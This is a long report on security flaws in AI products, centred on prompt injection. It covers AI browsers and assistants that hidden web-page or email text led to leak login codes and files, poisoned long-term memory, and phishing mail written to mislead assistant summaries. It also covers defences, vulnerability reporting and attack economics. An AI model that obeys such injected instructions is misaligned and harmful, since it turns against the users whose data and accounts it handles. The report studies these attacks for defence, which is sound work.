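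In August 2025, the browser maker Brave demonstrated an attack on Comet, a competing AI browser from Perplexity. When a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, instructions hidden in a comment made it fetch a one-time login code from the user's Gmail and post it as a reply. Perplexity made changes, but Brave said they did not completely fix the problem. In October, Brave reported further flaws in Comet and in another AI browser, Fellou.

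In June 2026, the security firm LayerX found the same weakness in six AI browsers and browser extensions, including Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Anthropic's Claude extension. LayerX built a malicious web page that got all six to copy a text file from the user's account on GitHub, a site for storing program code, and send it to the attacker, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. The file was a harmless stand-in for login details. LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the flaw, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three makers didn't reply.

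Another security firm, Zenity, presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat conference in August. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that a calendar invitation let Zenity take over a computer through Comet in about five seconds, because Comet could write to the computer's files. Perplexity has since fixed this. Zenity also got the Claude extension to send phishing emails and Gemini in Chrome to delete rented servers. Chrome did best overall. The researchers couldn't make it interfere with the user's files, and Google was the only one of the five makers to patch everything Zenity reported. The other makers said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or didn't consider them worth fixing.

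LayerX and Zenity both sell security products, and they chose to present demonstrations that worked. They didn't report how many attempts failed, so the results don't show how often a given browser would follow instructions on a malicious page. But the tests covered products from several companies, so a mistake by one company is unlikely to explain the results.

### Four reports in ten days

Four teams published research on AI agent security within about ten days in July 2026. The four studies differed more than Constantin (2026) suggested in *AI agent security*, which presented them all as attacks with one shared flaw.

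Manifold Security found that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome start one of nine preset tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail or calendar. Claude's extension waited for a click but didn't check that it came from the user. OffSeq, a site that tracks software flaws, notes that the attacker couldn't supply their own instructions, so this was an ordinary coding flaw and not prompt injection. The user still had to approve the task unless they had turned on a mode called "Act without asking". The Hacker News (2026) examined the extension's code and confirmed that the flaw was still there. As of 14 July there was no patch.

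Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian summary of Constantin's article, describes the work of another team, which included the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear. The team reported that fewer than ten poisoned examples in the training data could make a model write insecure code.

PromptArmor spent six weeks tracking changes to connectors, the add-ons that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports an average that works out to about 6,700 changes over that period. Some connectors gained permission to change data as well as read it. A company could approve a connector that only reads its customer records and later find that an assistant can edit them. The average doesn't show how many of the changes were risky.

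The remaining report was about assistants that keep notes between conversations. An attacker sends an email with false information or instructions, and the assistant saves these in its notes. This is the only one of the four that is clearly prompt injection.

### Instructions that stay in memory

Most prompt injections stop working when the conversation ends, but their effects can last longer if the assistant has long-term memory. The assistant saves notes about its user, such as a preferred airline or a colleague's role, and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. By then, there may be no sign that a note came from a stranger's email.

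Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested in July whether an email could plant a false memory in an AI agent. They used a real mail server and a mixture of harmless and malicious emails. The attacker could send only one email and got no feedback. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, didn't tell the user, and later acted on it in a new session. The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) against OpenClaw, a personal agent, running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Sonnet 4.6.

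The team got such high rates without access to the target by practising on its own agent, a surrogate for a whole product and not just for a network. A language model wrote candidate emails, the agent processed them, and the program rewarded the emails that planted a memory without alerting the user. After training, the model could write an email for a new target in one attempt.

The tests assumed that users don't inspect the agent's notes or follow its intermediate steps. That is realistic for many people, but a careful user could notice the change. *Bad Memory* (2026), another July study, found that success varied substantially between systems, models and attackers' aims, so the 87.5% shouldn't be read as typical. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the planted instruction does nothing until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as their finances,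 so a test on the day the email arrived could miss it.

The security company Varonis found a flaw in Microsoft's widely used Copilot Personal, CVE-2026-24301, and reported it to Microsoft in December 2025. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three connected weaknesses. A specially made link could open Copilot and immediately run a request that the attacker had written. The request could collect data from connected services such as Gmail and send it to the attacker. Separately, when the user asked for a summary of a web page, the page could add instructions to Copilot's memory while the summary looked normal.

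The first attack would have worked even if the model could perfectly distinguish its user from everyone else, because the surrounding software presented the attacker's request as the user's own. The memory flaw was indirect prompt injection. In one test, Varonis planted a memory that made Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless. Changing a password didn't remove false memories, which stayed until the user deleted them in Copilot's settings.

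TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* gives the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft released a fix on 18 August 2026, eight months after receiving the report, and Varonis had seen no sign that criminals had used the flaw. Varonis, which sells data security, wrote about the danger to businesses, but Microsoft said that enterprise customers were unaffected, according to ThreatCluster's *CoSnitch Attack Exposes Microsoft Copilot Vulnerabilities*. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes related flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version. These flaws (CVE-2026-24299) also combined data theft with lasting changes to memory, and Microsoft has patched them too.

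### Phishing mail written for two readers

The attacks described so far were all demonstrations by researchers. On 7 October 2026, the security company Barracuda reported finding instructions for AI assistants in real phishing emails, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The emails had a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden text for an assistant. A recipient who ignored the email might still open it if the assistant's inbox summary described it as legitimate or urgent.

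This attack needs much less from the assistant than EchoLeak did. The assistant only has to write a misleading summary that the recipient then acts on, without having to find secrets or send anything. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for an assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. Another example was a CV with instructions for a recruitment program to give the applicant full marks.

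Barracuda, which sells email protection, didn't say how widespread the campaign was. It also didn't report that any assistant obeyed the instructions or that anyone lost money as a result. Its account is therefore evidence that phishing gangs are trying prompt injection, but not that they are succeeding. Adding hidden text to an email they were going to send anyway takes almost no effort, so they may continue even if it rarely works.

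### Defences that try to recognise an attack

Many proposed defences try to stop the model from following hidden instructions without limiting what the assistant can do. Some add reminders of the user's request to the text, some train the model on known attacks, and others use a second model to look for suspicious instructions.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks that the team adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that emphasised the user's request, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95%.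 The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who beat the defences in every scenario they tried.

The designers had mostly tested their defences against attacks that didn't take those defences into account. Athalye and Carlini had found the same problem in a 2018 study of image classifiers.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power to test whether a defence could be beaten, regardless of how much computation it took. An attacker who sends a single email to a stranger is in a weaker position, but Zhang and colleagues showed that such an attacker can do the heavy computation beforehand on their own computer. The researchers' emails still worked against the defences they tried.

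Even a defence that stops 99% of attacks will let many through if there are enough of them. If a criminal sends 10,000 emails with hidden instructions and each reaches an assistant, about 100 attacks will succeed.

### Limiting what an assistant may do

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes obey a malicious email and make sure that little harm can follow. Data theft through prompt injection generally requires access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. Vedomosti calls this combination the "lethal triad". Removing any one of the three stops the theft but also makes the assistant less useful. An email assistant, for example, needs to read emails from outsiders.

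The simplest limit is to ask the user to approve sensitive actions. This works if the user reads and understands each request, but less well after many similar requests in a day. Approval also judges each step separately, so it can miss an attack that combines several steps. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested coding agents that read bug reports, run commands and post the results. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he explained that a command could pass a check because it looked safe, and the agent could then publish the output by default. This combination revealed secrets from Anthropic's code repository. Meged said that prompt injection only delivered the attack, and that the flaw was in how the surrounding software decided what to trust.

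Nassi and colleagues proposed that Gemini, after reading outside material, should need the user's approval to save memories or start another application. They also suggested running each request twice, once with the outside material and once without it. If a user asks for tomorrow's meetings and Gemini tries to open a window only when it has read the invitations, the software would stop and ask the user. The check would also interrupt some legitimate requests, such as "do what Anna's email asks", where the result should be different when Gemini reads the email.

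*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. CaMeL uses two language models with different jobs, and ordinary program code controls what they can do.

Suppose a user says, "Send Tuesday's minutes to the address in Bob's last email." The first model receives only this request. It writes a short program that finds Bob's last email, extracts an address, finds the minutes, and sends them. The second model reads the email and extracts the address, but it can't send messages or use any other tool. If the email says to forward all the user's passwords, the instruction has no effect on the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the email.

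The email could still contain a false address. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks these records before every action. For example, a company might allow confidential minutes to go only to its own employees. If the extracted address belongs to an outsider, the software blocks the message or asks the user for approval, regardless of what either model has written.

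CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone also has to write CaMeL's rules, and rules that are too strict produce more requests for approval. CaMeL doesn't stop an email from making its own summary misleading, so the phishing emails that Barracuda described could still work. It is also a poor fit for open-ended requests such as "deal with my inbox", because the first model can't plan the steps without knowing what the emails say.

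In their statements, the makers don't promise a complete fix. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Anthropic had written a month earlier that no browser agent was immune. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, also warned in December that there might never be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, because current language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. It advised designers to limit the damage a model can do if it follows injected instructions, and said a language model may be unsuitable for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

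## How the weaknesses were found and repaired, and why wide deployment raises the stakes

The table compares one well-documented case from each of the nine groups of products.

| Product | Who found the flaw | Access needed | Place of the flaw | Evidence on the real product | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google | Papernot and colleagues | Queries | Network | Misread 84% to 96% of altered digits, though the team had trained the classifiers itself | None reported |
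| CylancePROTECT antivirus | Skylight Cyber | A copy of the product | Network | Passed 340 of 384 malicious files | Patch after three days |
| Mobileye camera in 2016 Teslas | McAfee | A car to test | Network | Read a taped 35 mph sign as 85 | None planned for existing cameras |
| Face unlock on Android phones | Consumentenbond and Which? | A photograph of the owner | No effective liveness check | A photograph opened 42 of 110 models in 2019 and 19 of 48 in 2023 | Weakest readers can't approve payments |
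| Siri, Alexa and other voice assistants | Zhang, Yan and colleagues | An ultrasonic loudspeaker nearby | Microphone | Worked on phones, a watch, a smart speaker and a car | Needs a different microphone |
| OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models | Carlini and colleagues | Queries | Scores that the service returned | Copied the last layers for under $20 | OpenAI changed the service |
| ChatGPT | Nasr and colleagues | Queries | Text stored in the network | Recovered over 10,000 training passages | Fix for the attack used |
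| Gmail's spam filter | Google | Mail accounts | Training data | At least four large attempts by spammers, effect unknown | Not described |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Labs | One email to an employee | Network and surrounding software | Could send company data to an outsider | Fixed on Microsoft's servers after about four months |

Only Skylight had the network's weights. The other eight attacks needed only the access of an ordinary customer, or of a stranger with a photograph or an email address. Cylance is the only maker in the table known to have changed its network in response. Other makers mostly blocked one way of exploiting the weakness. The table leaves out attacks that failed, such as 28 of the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tried on cars.

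### How people found the flaws

Some discoveries were accidental, as when Szegedy's team came across adversarial examples while studying what single units in research networks represent. Papernot's team did not try such an attack on online services until 2016, and Morgulis's team did not report one on a production car until 2019.

When a product is closed, researchers can design an attack on a surrogate and hope it also works on the product. Graham-Cumming did this with a spam filter, Pearce and Landers with Proofpoint's scores, and Morgulis's team with road signs. This method requires little access to the product, but success on the surrogate doesn't reliably predict success on the product. Reverse engineering is more reliable because it can reveal the model's weights, but it requires skill and a copy of the product. Skylight used it on Cylance, and programmers used it to extract Apple's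 NeuralHash.

Consumer groups tested ordinary phones and counted how many they could unlock with a photograph, and Wang's team ran similar tests on cars. These tests are the most useful to a buyer because they also count the attacks that failed. Finally, some flaws were found because criminals were already exploiting them, as with Gmail and the Shanghai tax fraud. Only these cases show what criminals actually do, but the company under attack usually sees the evidence first and may never publish it.

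Findings don't always reach the people who need them. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) describe the Cylance bypass as a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters. Lowd and Meek had published that attack in 2005, so Cylance's engineers could have read about the weakness 14 years before Skylight found it in their product.

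### Why the reporting system fits poorly

The usual way to tell companies about a flaw is to give it a CVE number. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) describe the system in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. About 120 organisations could assign the numbers, and by August 2020 there were about 140,000 entries. An entry normally names a product and the affected versions. A company's scanning software compares the version on each computer with the entries and reports which computers need an update.

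The US National Vulnerability Database includes only flaws with a CVE number. When a regulation requires US civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, they usually take "known" to mean "in the database". Under that reading, they have no duty to act on a flaw without a CVE number.

Adversarial examples don't suit this system, because the same weakness affects virus scanners, sign readers and face recognisers from many makers. In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which had also published the notice about Cylance, tried to describe the weakness as a whole in a note numbered VU#425163. CERT/CC warned that an attacker can force wrong answers from classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks. In the cases it knew of, the attacks took between seconds and weeks of computing on ordinary hardware.

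The note calls this a vulnerability in the algorithm. CERT/CC notified no makers, and the note lists none, because it doesn't describe any particular product. The fields for rating severity are blank, so the page shows a score of 0. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, but it recommended adversarial training and ordinary safeguards around the network.

Gradient descent is probably not the root cause of these weaknesses. Daniely and Mehalel's later proof applies to untrained networks, and spammers got past naive Bayes filters, which don't use gradient descent. CERT/CC acknowledged that other kinds of machine learning can fail too, but limited its note to gradient descent.

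The note has no CVE number. Spring and two of the note's other authors considered what would happen if such flaws got one, and concluded that the written rules would allow it. There was a precedent, CVE-2004-2761, for a weakness in the hashing algorithm MD5. But programmers could replace MD5 with a stronger algorithm, and they have no such replacement for neural networks. If every classifier trained by gradient descent had a CVE number, companies would learn that a great many of their products were affected, but they would have no safe version to install.

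A related scheme, CWE, lists types of weakness instead of flaws in particular products. By 2020 it had one entry, CWE-1039, for recognition software that handles adversarial inputs badly. Designers can learn about the weakness from an entry like this, but a company can't use it to find out which of its products are vulnerable.

The Next Web's *Adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb, but no one cares* (2021) shows how little of the research had reached vulnerability databases. Researchers published around 1,100 papers on adversarial attacks in 2020, but a search of more than 145,000 records in the National Vulnerability Database found none on the subject. A search for "machine learning" returned five records, mostly for ordinary coding flaws. One, probably the Proofpoint entry, was about copying a model. A keyword search can miss entries that use other terms, but the public reports on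 HackerOne, a platform for rewarding people who find flaws, didn't mention adversarial attacks either.

Flaws in assistants, including EchoLeak and CoSnitch, have since received CVE numbers. The CVE system suits these flaws better because each number refers to particular failures in one company's product, such as a filter that missed a link. None of the numbers covers prompt injection in general.

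### Rewards, shared names and a legal duty

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A bounty works best when the company can reproduce the flaw and patch it, as Meta could with the flaw that Salt Labs reported in Manus. Companies have a harder time deciding what to pay for a prompt that works one time in ten, or when to consider the problem closed. When OpenAI opened its bounty programme in April 2023, it did not cover reports of unwanted answers from its models, saying that these were not separate bugs it could fix directly.

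*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system, with a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect honest researchers from legal action, and a way to send one report to every affected company. A shared channel would have suited LayerX, which found the same flaw in six browser products.

The US standards institute NIST has worked on common names for attacks. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives each kind of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. It lists 15 kinds for predictive systems, such as classifiers, and 13 for generative ones, such as chatbots, with some in both lists. EchoLeak can therefore have both a CVE number, which identifies the product to repair, and the label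 NISTAML.015, which people can use to find similar attacks and defences that might help.

The NIST list defines terms but doesn't record individual flaws, and companies don't have to use it. It has no entry for faulty sensors, so the ultrasound attack on microphones doesn't fit neatly under any of its entries.

In the European Union, some makers will have a legal duty to protect their systems. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

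Most of the products in the table would not be covered. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include spam filters or general-purpose chatbots, and it excludes software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle laws.

### What wide deployment changes

Spring and colleagues argue that a vulnerability depends on both the system and where people use it. Before there were self-driving cars, for example, a sticker on a stop sign couldn't exploit a weakness in a neural network. Wider use could make the same weaknesses more serious in several ways, some much better supported by evidence than others.

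**More users.** Suppose an attack succeeds on one user in 100,000. In a service with 1.2 billion users, about as many as ChatGPT has each week, it affects

1,200,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 12,000 people.

In a service with 1.2 million users, the same attack affects 12,000. This assumes that the attacker can reach every user, that the average chance of success stays the same, and that the company doesn't stop the attack partway. An attacker is unlikely to reach everybody. An attack by email, for example, needs people's addresses and works only on those who have connected an inbox to the assistant. If the attacker can reach only one user in ten this way, the number affected falls to 1,200.

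Companies are also more likely to notice an attack on a larger service. Suppose one victim in 100 reports the attack, and the company stops it after ten reports. On the large service, that would happen after about 1,000 victims instead of 12,000. On the small service, the 12 victims would probably send no reports, so the company might never find out. Popular products attract more researchers too. Bkav attacked Face ID within days of its launch, while many apps with neural networks have probably never had an outside test.

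But this advantage depends on quick repair. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and eight to fix CoSnitch. A criminal who had found either flaw first could have used it for as long as it went unnoticed.

**More reward for attackers.** The number of users also affects whether an attack is worth designing. Let C be the cost of designing it, N the number of targets, k the cost of reaching each target, s the chance of success, and g the gain from each success. The attacker's expected profit is

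N × (s × g − k) − C.

Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to design and a hundredth of a cent per person to send, succeeds on one target in 100,000, and brings in $500 per victim. Sending it to 1.2 million people loses about $4,100. Sending it to 1.2 billion people makes about $5.9 million, because the attacker pays for the design only once. This hypothetical example shows why criminals might ignore a weakness in a small product but exploit the same one in a popular product. They would still choose a different attack if it were cheaper.

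If several products contain the same network, one attack may work on all of them. Almeida's and Sun's teams both found that many Android apps share networks. Raff and colleagues note that attackers can easily guess some details of a product's design because so many makers start from networks trained on ImageNet.

Reliance on one algorithm is known as algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields of a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm without any attack. If several employers rank applicants with the same algorithm, they can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for any one employer using it alone.

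Sharing one network among many apps makes it far more likely that an attacker will defeat all of them. Suppose ten apps each have their own network, and an attacker has a 1% chance of defeating each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of defeating all ten is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If all ten apps share one network, the probability is 1%, because the attacker has to defeat only that network. The average number of defeated apps is 0.1 in both cases, so sharing doesn't increase the average damage from these attempts.

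There is good evidence that apps share networks, but much less evidence that criminals have exploited this. The results on cars suggest that differences between products offer some protection, since the attacks that worked on one car failed on the others. But a supplier that improves a shared network can protect many apps at once, if the app makers install the new version.

According to CERT/CC's note, the impact of a wrong answer depends on the network's purpose and the systems around it, such as a cruise control that follows road signs. Prompt injection was mostly a nuisance in 2022, but by 2025 it could expose company files and control home appliances because makers had connected assistants to them. This added access is the best-supported reason for concern, since it increased the damage without the models having to become any easier to fool.

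Flaws on millions of devices are sometimes repaired faster than flaws on a company's own servers. Cylance, for example, sent its customers a patch in three days, much faster than Microsoft repaired Copilot. The main difficulty is with hardware, such as microphones, that an update can't replace. Makers may also decide that an old product isn't worth changing, as Tesla and Mobileye did with the 2016 cameras.

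### Whether real attackers use these methods

Criminals may have little use for most of the methods that researchers develop. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

The team then examined a phishing detector that a security company was using. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages, which human analysts had to check. (Vassilev and colleagues give the number as 4,600.) Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data, but the team identified 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector. Their makers had used simple tricks, such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

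The pages that reached analysts were unlikely to include the most successful attacks, because a well-computed change would make the detector confident that a phishing page was safe, and no analyst would see it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

They also give reasons why computed attacks may not be worth the effort. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, and a spammer has to get through all of them. The outer layers block attacks that need many attempts, and few messages reach the innermost layer, where deep learning is most useful. The filter also delays its response, which makes it harder for a spammer to learn which change helped. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the teams in first and third place relied only on their own expertise and needed 320 and 608 queries respectively.

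Researchers rarely consider such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the human effort.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, which is easier than computing a sticker that fools the network. Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, was a co-author. They argue that many proposed defences assume an attacker whose changes must be almost invisible, although few real attackers need to hide their changes that well. For example, people who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers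 can see the difference but still want to watch.

Newer papers also question how practical these attacks are. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on real cloud services worked less well than earlier papers suggested. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical against software that detects network intruders, because outsiders can't inspect or query the software. It repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection.

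Raff and colleagues go further and argue that most companies shouldn't pay for a network that resists attacks. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary network, z the accuracy lost by defending it, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ, and a mistake on an attacker's input costs cₐ. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary network, while the defended network makes mistakes on attacks no more often than on other inputs. The average cost per input is

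ordinary network: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

defended network: (1 − A + z) × (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the defence is worthwhile only if it reduces accuracy by less than the undefended network's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and one attack in every 100 inputs, that limit is 0.95 percentage points. The defended CIFAR-10 networks in VanillaBench were on average 7.6 points less accurate. Raff and colleagues add that training a defended network can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

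The result depends heavily on how much damage an attack does. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the defence is worthwhile up to a loss of 8.7 points. But even the best CIFAR-10 network gets about a quarter of pictures wrong under attack. With that failure rate and a loss of 7.6 points, the defended network would lead to about as much total damage as the ordinary one, and it would also need extra training.

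Raff and colleagues therefore recommend cheaper measures, such as restricting who can query the network, checking a random sample of its answers, and retraining it often enough that attacks go out of date. They make an exception for products that customers can take apart, such as Cylance. That exception covers many everyday products, including phone apps and antivirus programs, because anyone can get a copy.

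Google's experience with Gmail shows that spammers do try poisoning, which skeptics call unrealistic. If the accusations about distillation are accurate, some AI companies consider it worthwhile to copy a model, although the skeptics question why anybody would do that instead of building one.

Criminals do attack neural networks, even if they don't calculate gradients. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a service that checks identities for US state agencies, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020. That figure includes failed attempts. People used masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, US prosecutors said that a man in New Jersey had worn wigs to get fake driving licences past the check, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The Daily Swig's *Adversarial attacks against machine learning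 systems* reports that protesters have used stickers and make-up against face recognition cameras, but doesn't describe how well this worked.

An attacker can also search for effective changes without a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a criminal could try random changes to a file and keep the best ones. Graham-Cumming took much the same approach in his 2004 experiment with random words. This kind of search may take more attempts, but it requires no knowledge of how neural networks work.

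Attackers have most reason to use computed changes when simpler tricks fail and the reward is large. Neither condition seems to hold for road signs, since it is easy to cover a sign and hard to profit from doing so. Both may hold for antivirus products. Attackers have little need for gradients in prompt injection, because they can write instructions in ordinary language. Barracuda has found such instructions in real phishing emails.
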